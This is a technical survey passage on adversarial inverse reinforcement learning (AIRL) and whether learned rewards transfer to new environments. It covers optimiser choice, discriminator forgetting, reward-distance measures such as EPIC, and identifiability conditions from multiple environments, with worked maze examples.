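The reinforcement learning method that AIRL uses for its policy updates seems to affect transfer. Zhang and colleagues report that three papers between 2020 and 2022 combined AIRL with SAC and found that the rewards transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested all four pairings of PPO and SAC, using one optimiser to learn the reward and either the same one or the other to train the new policy.

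Their tests extend the original maze and ant experiments. Besides the maze with a moved wall, they transferred rewards to a maze with several walls, learning them in either a simple or a more complicated source maze. Besides the disabled ant, they used one with legs twice as long. For comparison, they trained SAC on the true reward in each target environment, and they also tried behavioural cloning and a more recent off-policy inverse reinforcement learning method.

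On four simulated robots, SAC learned to imitate faster than PPO and performed close to the demonstrator's level. But the rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, whichever optimiser trained the new policy. In all five transfers, the best combination was to learn the reward with PPO in the source environment and train the new policy with SAC in the target environment. This performed close to SAC trained on the true reward. In the harder maze, rewards learned in the simple source environment worked about as well as those learned in the complicated one.

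Zhang and colleagues also checked that their results did not depend on exactly when they stopped training. They saved the reward at five random points late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps in the maze and between 9 and 10 million on the ant. All the saved rewards gave good results in the target environment. On the ant, the reward was still changing after 4 million steps, so stopping there would make the method look worse than it is.

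This is the most favourable evidence for AIRL, but it is hard to compare with the earlier 41% because the scores appear only as curves and the comparison policy comes from SAC instead of TRPO. The figures show five seeds "in the target environment", but it is unclear whether each seed also learned its own reward. If all five shared one reward, the spread between them would omit the variation between learned rewards, which matters most to someone who runs the method once.

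The pseudocode passes the source policy's training signal, f − log π, to the target environment instead of g alone. That signal vanishes at convergence, so successful transfer with it would be surprising, and the pseudocode may not match the program that produced the curves.

### Why SAC might spoil the reward

Zhang and colleagues' first explanation is SAC's entropy bonus. They derive a learned reward with an extra term, γαE[log π(a′|s′)], where α is the weight of the bonus. This term depends on the source policy, so it would tie the reward to the source dynamics. However, the derivation assumes a demonstrator who is optimal without an entropy bonus. If there are finitely many actions and each state has a single best one, this demonstrator takes the best action with probability 1, and the extra term disappears because log 1 = 0.

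Entropy can also distort the reward if it is counted twice. AIRL's signal, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus with a temperature of 1, so SAC with α = 1 doubles it. In the earlier example of one state and two actions, where the demonstrator chooses 80% and 20%, the learner would then settle at 67% and 33%. The best f would stay correct, because both agents are always in the same state. In a larger environment, the more random learner visits different states from the demonstrator, so the visit term log(d_E/d_π) in the best f persists and becomes part of the learned reward. The size of this effect depends on α. Entropy does not by itself prevent transfer, since Fu and colleagues achieved it with an entropy weight of 1.0 in the maze and 0.1 on the ant.

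In their follow-up, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou attribute the problem to variance. SAC learns from data that an earlier policy collected. They model the correction for this mismatch as a ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action, and show that the ratio adds noise to every update. However, standard SAC does not use this ratio, because it draws the next action from the current policy. The calculation also uses a variance formula for products of independent quantities, although both factors depend on the same sampled action.

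The experiments can't separate the effects of entropy and variance, because PPO and SAC differ in both. Testing an off-policy method without an entropy bonus would help. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its imitation results in the source maze varied greatly across ten seeds, so it never produced a reliable reward to transfer. Rewards learned with PPO transferred better whichever explanation is right, but this finding comes from one group's tests on variants of two tasks.

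### Failure on Atari

The transfer tests all use compact states, such as the position of a point or the joint angles of a robot. Tucker and colleagues tried AIRL on Atari video games, where each state is a stack of images containing 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for the simulated humanoid. Game rewards are also abrupt, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. Demonstrators may dodge an obstacle to the left or to the right, so a reward that averages over the two can steer the agent into it.

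One baseline version of AIRL used convolutional networks, which suit images, and left most of the method unchanged. It learned from eight recorded games played by a PPO agent. On Atari games it never did better than a random policy. In Enduro, a racing game, it scored zero, while the PPO agent scored over 400.

Tucker and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was memorising its training data, since each update used only 1,024 steps of the learner's play. They added play from earlier versions of the policy, kept the mean and spread of the reward fixed during training, and compressed the images before passing them to the reward network. In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, adding the earlier play was enough to bring AIRL close to the demonstrator's performance, and compressing the images made no difference. State-only and state-action rewards did about equally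 well.

On Enduro, the improved versions scored some points but remained far below the demonstrator. The agent learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but it kept hitting other cars. These 2018 experiments tested imitation within a single game, not transfer. They show that AIRL's early success on simulated robots did not extend to image inputs without further work, and that on Enduro it had not yet produced a reward worth testing in a changed game.

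## Why can a reward that produced a good policy fail to train another one?

In AIRL, the discriminator changes between policy updates, so the learner's final behaviour reflects a long series of rewards. A new policy trained only on the last of these rewards can fail to learn the task, even in the source environment and even when the demonstrations determine the true reward up to a constant.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports this failure in the point-mass maze from Fu and colleagues' transfer test. The policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished reward in the same maze averaged −27.3. With the state-action reward, the score fell from −5.05 to −30.7. The maze was unchanged, so a change in dynamics cannot explain the drop.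 The results probably overstate AIRL's typical performance, because Gleave and colleagues trained five AIRL models of each type and kept the one that did best under the true reward.

### What the discriminator forgets

The discriminator only has to separate the demonstrations from the learner's recent behaviour. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can therefore "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes the final reward difficult to optimise from scratch.

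In the six-cell maze, a learner that still wanders at random often enters cell 5, and the discriminator lowers the reward there. Once the learner always takes the direct route, neither its samples nor the demonstrations include cell 5, so the discriminator's gradient has no term for that cell. A table with one number per cell would keep the old low value, but a neural network uses the same weights for every cell, so each update for cells 1, 2 and 3 also shifts its output for cell 5. Suppose the output there is 2 below the goal's and each update moves it up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 400 updates, the total shift has a standard deviation of 2, which gives cell 5 about a one in six chance of having a higher reward than the goal. A new policy trained on this reward starts out wandering, so it will find cell 5 even though the old learner never goes there.

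The samples that Fu and colleagues mix in from the previous 20 iterations help only with behaviour that the learner gave up recently, and older samples introduce an error of their own. Suppose half of the learner's samples come from the random policy at the start of training and half from a policy that matches the demonstrator. The demonstrator's log-probability of going right is 0 in both cell 1 and cell 2, but the random policy's samples alone raise the best f for that move to log(1.00/0.865) = 0.15 in cell 1 and log(0.90/0.599) = 0.41 in cell 2.

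Gleave and colleagues' results are consistent with forgetting, but also with a reward that was never correct off the learner's route. They say only that the rewards seem reasonable on the transitions the learner makes and fail on the transitions made by a policy starting from scratch. Qureshi and colleagues trained new policies on AIRL's state-only reward in a similar maze with much better results, so the failure is not inevitable.

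### Rewards away from the demonstrations

A reward may also give a new policy too little guidance in states that the demonstrations never covered. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *BC-IRL* with a point that moves on a plane towards a goal at the centre. The four demonstrations each start from a different corner and last five steps. AIRL learned a state-only reward shaped like an X, which is high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so it doesn't show an agent that starts between the arms which way to go.

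Their own method, BC-IRL, changes what the reward has to achieve. It updates the policy on the current reward, measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward to shrink that gap:

θ_new = θ + α × (policy gradient under reward r)

loss = E over demonstrations [(π_new(s) − a)²]

The reward affects the loss only through the policy update, so the method differentiates through that update. The update uses states the learner explored, so the rewards for those states receive a training signal even if the demonstrator never visited them.

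Suppose an agent on a line chooses where to land in a single step. The demonstrator lands at 1. The learner's landing points have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and two attempts land at 0.3 and 0.5. With a learning rate of α = 0.01, the policy gradient moves the mean by 0.05 × (r(0.5) − r(0.3)). Raising r(0.5) or lowering r(0.3) moves the learner towards 1, so BC-IRL does both. A maximum entropy method would lower the reward at both points, because the learner landed there, and raise it only at 1. BC-IRL thus learns a reward that rises towards the goal. In the plane, its reward looked like a bowl centred on the goal.

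Szot and colleagues then trained new policies on each finished reward, first from the original starting areas and then from areas that did not overlap with them. The comparison includes f-IRL, which matches the distribution of states the demonstrator visits, and an exact version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The numbers are final distances to the goal, averaged over three seeds:

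| Method | Learner during reward training | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

In Gleave and colleagues' maze, guided cost learning produced an almost perfect policy, but its reward could not train another one. The same happened with AIRL, although its reward worked from the old starting positions and failed on average from the new ones.

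AIRL's average distance of 0.53 from the goal probably comes from two good runs and one bad one. The paper reports a standard error of 0.78, but three non-negative numbers with a mean of 0.53 cannot have a standard error above 0.53. If 0.78 is instead the standard deviation across seeds, it fits two runs that ended about 0.08 from the goal and one that ended about 1.43 away. With 15 million training steps instead of 5 million, policies trained on AIRL's reward ended 0.08 from the goal. The reward was highest in nearly the right place, and the new policies needed longer to find it.

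An off-centre obstacle made the task harder for every method. BC-IRL's own learner ended 0.08 from the goal, but new policies trained on its reward ended 0.62 from the goal when they began at the old starts and 0.79 when they began at new ones. AIRL's learner ended 0.62 from the goal, and new policies trained on its reward ended 1.42 from it in both cases. BC-IRL's reward therefore trained new policies better than AIRL's did, but they still performed worse than BC-IRL's own learner.

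Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated Fetch robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with sides of 20 cm. New goals came from larger cubes that included the first one. The table gives success rates for new policies trained on each reward and for old policies reused without further training:

| Side of the new cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | AIRL policy | Cloned policy |
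|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

The original cube fills only an eighth of the 40 cm cube, so AIRL's reward extended somewhat beyond the demonstrated goals. In the 55 cm cube, however, it did no better than copying the old policy. (Another table in the paper gives 38% instead of 34%, which does not change this.) More demonstrations from the same small cube did not help there: AIRL's reward led to 42% success with 5 demonstrations and 38% with 100.

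In a third task, each finger of a three-fingered robot had to reach its own target. The fingers ended about twice as far from their targets under new policies trained on AIRL's reward as under those trained on BC-IRL's. All three tasks change where the agent starts or where the goal is but keep the dynamics the same. A reward that fails under these changes is unlikely to do better when the dynamics change too, because new dynamics also lead the agent to new states.

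### Rewards that change how long an episode lasts

The sign of the reward matters if episodes can end early. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the usual formulas for turning D into a reward favour either long or short episodes, whatever the demonstrations contain. GAIL's −log(1 − D) favours long episodes because it is never negative, so every extra step adds to the total, while the alternative log D is never positive and favours short ones.

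Suppose the maze episode ends when the agent enters cell 3, with no reward afterwards. The table compares a two-step episode with one that never ends, for γ = 0.9 and the same D at every step:

| Learner's reward | D = 0.5, two steps | D = 0.5, endless | D = 0.1, two steps | D = 0.1, endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.32 | 6.93 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| log D | −1.32 | −6.93 | −4.37 | −23.03 |
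| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | −4.17 | −21.97 |

With −log(1 − D), an agent earns about five times as much reward by never reaching the goal. With log D, it does best by finishing as soon as possible, which suits the maze but would teach a walking robot to fall over immediately if a fall ends the episode. AIRL's signal, in the last row, can be positive or negative. Early in training it is mostly negative, because the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the demonstrator and D is low. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners then often end episodes early instead of imitating the demonstrator.

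A discriminator that responds to the learner's behaviour does not solve the problem. In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both agents' steps, so D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3. The backward move has D = 0. With γ = 0.99, the reward −log(1 − D) gives the direct route a discounted return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78 and the loop 2.44. The loop has the higher return unless γ is below about 0.73.

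The same bias can make an algorithm look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward includes a bonus for staying up, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, so the policy received a constant reward of 0.69 per step and learned nothing from demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and beat behavioural cloning. A good imitation score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the reward contains anything worth transferring.

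They fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode, which AIRL's loss omits. They add this state to every finished episode and mark it with an extra input, so the discriminator's output there depends on how often the demonstrator and the learner are in it. If D is 0.5 everywhere, including this state, the two-step episode now also has a return of 6.93, so finishing no longer lowers the return. If the learner finishes less often than the demonstrator, D is higher in the absorbing state and finishing raises the return.

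Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach or push a block quickly. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method soon learned the task. The correction also works with AIRL's discriminator, but anyone who then transfers the learned reward to a task with variable episode length has to transfer the absorbing state's reward as well as g.

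### Features that coincide with the goal

A reward model can also reward a feature that merely coincided with success. In the maze, the goal, cell 3, is in the rightmost column. A reward of 1 for being in that column explains the demonstrations, since cell 3 is the closest cell in it. After a wall closes the passage between cells 2 and 3, the agent reaches the column at cell 6 and has no reason to continue up to the goal.

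*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion, meaning that a model relies on accidental correlations while learning a reward. A related failure can occur even when the agent trains on the true reward. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right during training, and agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

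The most detailed experiments use comparisons between pairs of recorded behaviours, not adversarial training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks by applying the true reward to behaviour of varying quality. They trained a neural network to predict which behaviour was better, tested it on new pairs, and then trained a policy on its reward:

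| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network therefore learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both decrease as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps decreasing past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

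In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how the reward changes with each input, and found a slight positive weight on joint speed. Fast movement had been weakly correlated with reward in the data. A small weight hardly matters at ordinary speeds, but a policy can make the joints move very fast. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds improved reaching, almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which is necessary for computing the reward.

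Leaving out a relevant input can be just as harmful. When the reward model for feeding received no information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even without observing the food.

Tien and colleagues also checked whether the policy optimiser was at fault. In the reaching task, the spinning policy had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, while a policy trained on the true reward had only 3.4. The optimiser had succeeded, so the fault was in the reward. AIRL users can run a similar check without knowing the true reward, by comparing the new policy's return under the learned reward with that of the demonstrations in the source environment. If the new policy's return is lower, the optimiser has failed to find behaviour that the reward ranks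 higher, as in Szot and colleagues' shorter runs. If its return is higher and it still behaves badly, the reward is wrong.

Adversarial training partly protects against these errors. If AIRL's learner began to spin, that behaviour would enter the discriminator's training data and the reward for speed would fall. In the maze, the learner's early visits to cell 6 would lower the reward for the rightmost column. But the protection lasts only as long as the discriminator retains the correction. Demonstrations are also less varied than the data used by Tien and colleagues, who deliberately included poor behaviour, so they make it harder to distinguish the goal from whatever accompanies it.

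### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training a new policy is a slow way to detect a bad reward, and it only tests the reward in the environment where the policy trains. Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the learned reward directly with the true one, using a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores differences due to potential shaping and positive scaling.

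The first step replaces each reward by a canonical version:

C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently. If shaping raises the potential of s′, then r(s,a,s′) rises by γ times that amount and γr(s′,A,S′) falls by the same amount. The potential of s cancels in the same way, and the last term removes constants. The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. This correlation is 1 if one canonical reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and −1 if the multiple is negative. The distance is

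EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

so it runs from 0 to 1, and two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

The two-state environment that broke Theorem 5.1, where the actions have no effect and the true reward is 1 in L and 0 in R, makes a small test. The shaped reward in the table adds next-state shaping with a potential of 1 in L and 0 in R. The swapped reward is the counterexample to the theorem, which pays in R instead of L. With γ = 0.9 and all transitions equally likely:

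| Transition | True | Shaped | Swapped | Canonical, true or shaped | Canonical, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| L to R | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| R to L | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| R to R | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.45 |

The true and shaped rewards have the same canonical form, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. The swapped reward has a correlation of −1 with the true one, which gives the maximum distance of 1. EPIC thus detects a reward that works perfectly in the source environment but fails completely when the actions start to matter.

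*STARC* (2023), a general framework for reward distances, restates EPIC as half the distance between the two canonical rewards after each is scaled to length 1. In the example, scaling turns every 0.45 into 1, so the two rewards are 2 apart and their EPIC distance is 1. *STARC* describes another measure, DARD, as a Pearson distance like EPIC, but with a different canonical form. DARD takes the dynamics into account, and Tien and colleagues suggest it as an alternative for detecting misleading rewards.

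### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that the loss from using reward B in place of reward A is at most

16 K ‖A‖ × EPIC(A,B) / (1 − γ)

where ‖A‖ measures the size of reward A. The number K must be large enough that K times the coverage distribution is at least the probability of every transition, at every time step, under the optimal policies for both rewards. The bound applies to any dynamics for which such a K exists, so it covers transfer as well as the source environment.

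In practice the constant is very large. The six-cell maze has 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 combinations of state, action and next state, so K is 144 under uniform coverage. If ‖A‖ is the root-mean-square reward, it is 0.41 for the true reward, and the bound is about 9,400 times the distance. An agent that starts in cell 1 can lose at most 8.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the distance is below 0.0009.

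Distances can still predict which rewards will work. In the point-mass maze, Gleave and colleagues compared AIRL's rewards with one fitted directly to samples of the true reward and one learned from comparisons. They also built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured EPIC in the source maze on transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a policy that switches between the two:

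| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixed | Score in target maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −29.1 |

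AIRL's rewards were much further from the true reward than the other two learned rewards were, and new policies trained on them did much worse. AIRL's state-action reward was more than 0.71 from the true reward under all three distributions, so the canonical forms of the two rewards were negatively correlated. AIRL had less information, since the other two methods used labels based on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also did little to tune AIRL, because they were evaluating distances, not learning algorithms.

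The main weakness of EPIC, which Mirage exposes, is that it can miss errors on transitions that are rare in the distribution used to compare rewards. Neither the random policy nor the expert often reaches the remote spot, so under both distributions Mirage looks better than the reward fitted directly to the true one. Only the mixed policy goes around the wall and then wanders far enough to reveal the error. Tien and colleagues found the same effect with noisy comparisons. The noise made the learned rewards look closer to the true reward on the training data, but further from it on the transitions that new policies reached.

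### Small errors and large losses

A low average error on the training data therefore does not guarantee a low loss. Suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere in the original maze except in cell 5, where it is 2 instead of 0, and that one training sample in 1,000 comes from cell 5. The average error is 0.002. A policy trained on this reward goes to cell 5 and stays there, losing the full 8.1. If one sample in a million comes from cell 5, the average error falls to 0.000002, but the loss stays the same.

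Gleave and colleagues' bound allows for this through K, which is at least 1,000 in the first case and a million in the second. If the training distribution is fixed and covers every transition, a small enough error guarantees a small loss, but how small the error must be depends on the rarest transition that a policy might exploit. If one sample in 1,000 came from cell 5 and there were no errors elsewhere, an average error below 0.001 would be safe, because the reward in cell 5 would be less than the goal's. Demonstrations rarely provide such coverage, since a competent demonstrator avoids most of the states where a wrong reward could do harm.

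Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and placing more trust in those that agree. Disagreement between AIRL runs is a useful warning, because at most one group can be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because runs that share demonstrations and inputs can all make the same mistake, such as rewarding the rightmost column.

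## When do demonstrations from several environments make transfer possible?

Demonstrations from a second environment can rule out a wrong reward, because shaping that hides an error under one set of dynamics often fails to hide it under another. Suppose that demonstrators with the same true reward r act in two environments, and that a learned reward r′ explains the behaviour of both. In the first environment, r′ − r must be shaping with some potential φ₁ under the first dynamics. In the second, it must be shaping with some potential φ₂ under the second dynamics. But r′ − r is the same function in both cases, so for every state and action

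γE₁[φ₁(s′)|s,a] − φ₁(s) = γE₂[φ₂(s′)|s,a] − φ₂(s)

Here E₁ and E₂ average over the next state under the two dynamics. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknown potentials. Constant potentials always solve them. If these are the only solutions, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on actions.

### Letting the learner choose the environments

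The idea of using several environments to remove ambiguity about the reward goes back at least to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). In their model, the learner chooses the environments, the demonstrator acts optimally without an entropy bonus, and the reward depends only on the state.

If the observed policy is optimal in one environment, the reward must satisfy a set of linear inequalities requiring that no other action be better than the observed one. The rewards that satisfy them form a polytope (a region with flat sides), and each new environment can rule out some of these rewards.

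Amin and Singh call ambiguity about the reward representational if no experiment can remove it, and experimental otherwise. For example, no experiment can distinguish state rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) from (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because subtracting 1 from the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second, so both lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, so Amin and Singh only ask an algorithm to identify rewards that are not constant. They show that a learner who can choose any dynamics can eliminate the experimental ambiguity with a number of environments that grows only logarithmically.

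A simple case shows why so few experiments can be enough. Suppose the worst state has reward 0, the best has reward 1, and the learner wants to know the reward of a third state, Y. The learner builds an environment in which one action leads to Y forever, and the other leads to the best state forever with probability p and to the worst state forever otherwise. If the demonstrator chooses Y when p is 0.5, the reward of Y is at least 0.5, and the next environment can use p = 0.75. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten environments narrow it to about 0.001.

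Most experimenters cannot create environments with whatever dynamics they like. Amin and Singh report that when a learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, a greedy algorithm is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm always picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the reward.

### Two environments or two discount factors

For soft-optimal demonstrators, Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough. They call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations for φ₁ and φ₂ have only constant solutions. The two environments may differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both.

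Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this definition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T₁ and T₂ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Place I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂, and stack the resulting blocks for all the actions. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

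rank of the stacked matrix = 2n − 1

The matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown potential. If its rank is 2n − 1, only the harmless constant is undetermined. Adding more blocks extends the test to three or more environments.

The six-cell maze shows how much the choice of the second environment matters. Suppose the first demonstrator acts in the original maze and the second in the maze with the new wall between cells 2 and 3. Every cell has at least one action that leaves the agent in place in both mazes. For such an action, the equation becomes γφ₁(s) − φ₁(s) = γφ₂(s) − φ₂(s), so φ₁ and φ₂ must be equal in every cell. Only one move differs between the two mazes, going right from cell 2. It leads to cell 3 in the first and back to cell 2 in the second, so its equation gives

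γφ(3) − φ(2) = γφ(2) − φ(2)

and therefore φ(3) = φ(2). The new wall has removed one of the five harmful free numbers and left the other four.

Changing the controls works much better. Suppose the second maze has the original walls, but pressing "up" moves the agent right, "right" moves it down, "down" moves it left and "left" moves it up. The 24 equations then hold only if all twelve potentials are equal. Changing only the discount factor has the same effect.

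| Second environment | Rank (11 needed) | Harmful free numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| Same maze | 6 | 5 |
| New wall between cells 2 and 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Controls rotated by a quarter turn | 11 | 0 |
| Same maze, different discount factor | 11 | 0 |

Varying the discount factor helps because shaping offsets changes in immediate reward with changes in future value weighted by γ, and demonstrators with different discount factors weight future value differently. One shaped reward equals the demonstrator's advantage in the original maze, ignoring the entropy bonus. Under this reward, going down from cell 1 lowers the return by 1.54 for any discount factor, because the best moves afterward all earn zero. Under the true reward, going down lowers the return by 1.54 for a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 but only 0.375 for one with γ = 0.5. The demonstrator with γ = 0.5 will therefore go down more often than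 it would under the shaped reward.

Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough exactly when the environment meets the condition for identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator. The maze meets this condition, but a checkerboard on which every move changes the colour does not. An experimenter who doubts the state-only assumption could therefore drop it and add a second demonstrator with a different discount factor, if both discount factors are known.

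### Variables that nobody controls

Some ambiguity in the reward can remain no matter how many environments the demonstrations come from. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one whose changes depend only on its own previous value. Weather and market prices are typical examples.

To see why, let z be the exogenous variable and add any function c(z) to the reward. The agent can't influence z, so the expected total of these additions is the same whatever it does. In each environment, some potential that depends only on z produces exactly this addition. The robot battery from the earlier example is exogenous if it drains at the same rate whatever the robot does.

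The addition is harmless as long as the agent cannot control the variable. Rolland and colleagues therefore require less than full identification of the reward. A set of training environments generalises to a particular target environment if every reward that fits the training demonstrations produces an optimal policy in the target. They prove that this holds if and only if a demonstrator in the target would provide no further information about the reward, and they give a rank test for this condition.

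In the maze, demonstrations with and without the wall between cells 2 and 3 force those two cells to have the same potential. The learned reward will transfer to a maze in which the passage works only half the time, because the shaping is the same whether the agent ends up in cell 2 or cell 3. It may not transfer to a maze with a wall between cells 5 and 6. A potential of 10 in cell 6 and 0 elsewhere still fits both sets of demonstrations, and it gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going right from cell 5. Once the wall is there, an agent can push against it and collect 9 at every step, far more than it would earn at the goal.

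Rolland and colleagues tested these conditions using the demonstrators' exact policies. In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the number needed. In a 100-cell grid where moves did not always go as intended, either two noise levels or two discount factors were enough to recover an action-dependent reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues then added a wind direction to the state of a grid world, which made the reward impossible to identify. The reward learned from four demonstrators, each facing a different wind distribution, still produced the right policy under a new distribution. Adding more demonstrators did not reduce the ambiguity. They conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

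Their last example is an economic model in which a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799, but two levels of random variation gave only 552. The reward still transferred to a third, much more volatile setting. It also became fully identifiable when they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, capital left after depreciation, and investment. A restriction on the form of the reward can thus replace further environments, if the restriction is correct.

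### Why passing the rank test is not enough

A rank test has a yes-or-no answer, and small errors can change it. If someone estimates the transition probabilities of one random environment twice, from separate samples, the two estimates will differ slightly and may look like two informative environments. Rolland and colleagues offer a safeguard. Let ε bound the error in each transition matrix, and let σ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close it is to having too low a rank. The condition holds for the true dynamics if

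σ > ε × √(2k) × (the larger discount factor)

With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, σ must be more than about 2.5 times the error.

This safeguard deals with errors in the dynamics but not with errors in estimating the demonstrators' policies from a limited number of recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that errors in the estimated policies can ruin transfer even when the dynamics are known exactly and the rank condition holds.

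The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75, so the demonstrator chooses at random and reveals nothing about the reward. In the second, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.25, except action 0 in state 0, which has a slightly higher probability of 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

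The opposite reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, fits the first demonstrator perfectly and the second almost perfectly if β is small. With β = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the second demonstrator takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and about 50.2% under the opposite reward. An observer would need roughly 50,000 visits to state 0 for this difference to reach two standard errors.

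In a third environment, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, while action 1 moves it permanently to state 1. Here an agent that optimizes the opposite reward loses 4.81 in true value. (The formula printed in the paper places this choice in state 1, but the reported loss matches a choice in state 0.) More demonstrations would eventually expose the error, but the number needed can't be estimated from the rank condition.

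### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with the angles between subspaces. In each environment, the reward changes that shaping can hide form an "unidentifiable subspace" with one dimension for each state. The unidentifiable subspaces of two environments overlap in the changes that neither demonstrator can reveal.

Principal angles measure the overlap between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair that gave the first. For two environments with the same discount factor, the first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is zero only if the subspaces also share a non-constant reward. A positive second angle is therefore equivalent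 to the rank condition, and its size also shows how easily errors in the data lead to errors in the reward.

A picture in two dimensions explains the effect of a small angle. Each demonstrator confines the learned reward to a strip around the true one, and the width of the strip depends on the amount of data. If two strips cross at a right angle, they leave a small square. If they are nearly parallel, they leave a long, thin diamond, whose far ends are a long way from the true reward. For a second principal angle θ, the reward error can be 1/sin(θ/2) times the error within each strip, and the bound on the loss grows with the square of this factor:

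| Second principal angle | Factor for the reward error | Factor for the loss bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.4 | 2 |
| 30° | 3.9 | 15 |
| 10° | 11.5 | 132 |
| 1° | 115 | 13,100 |

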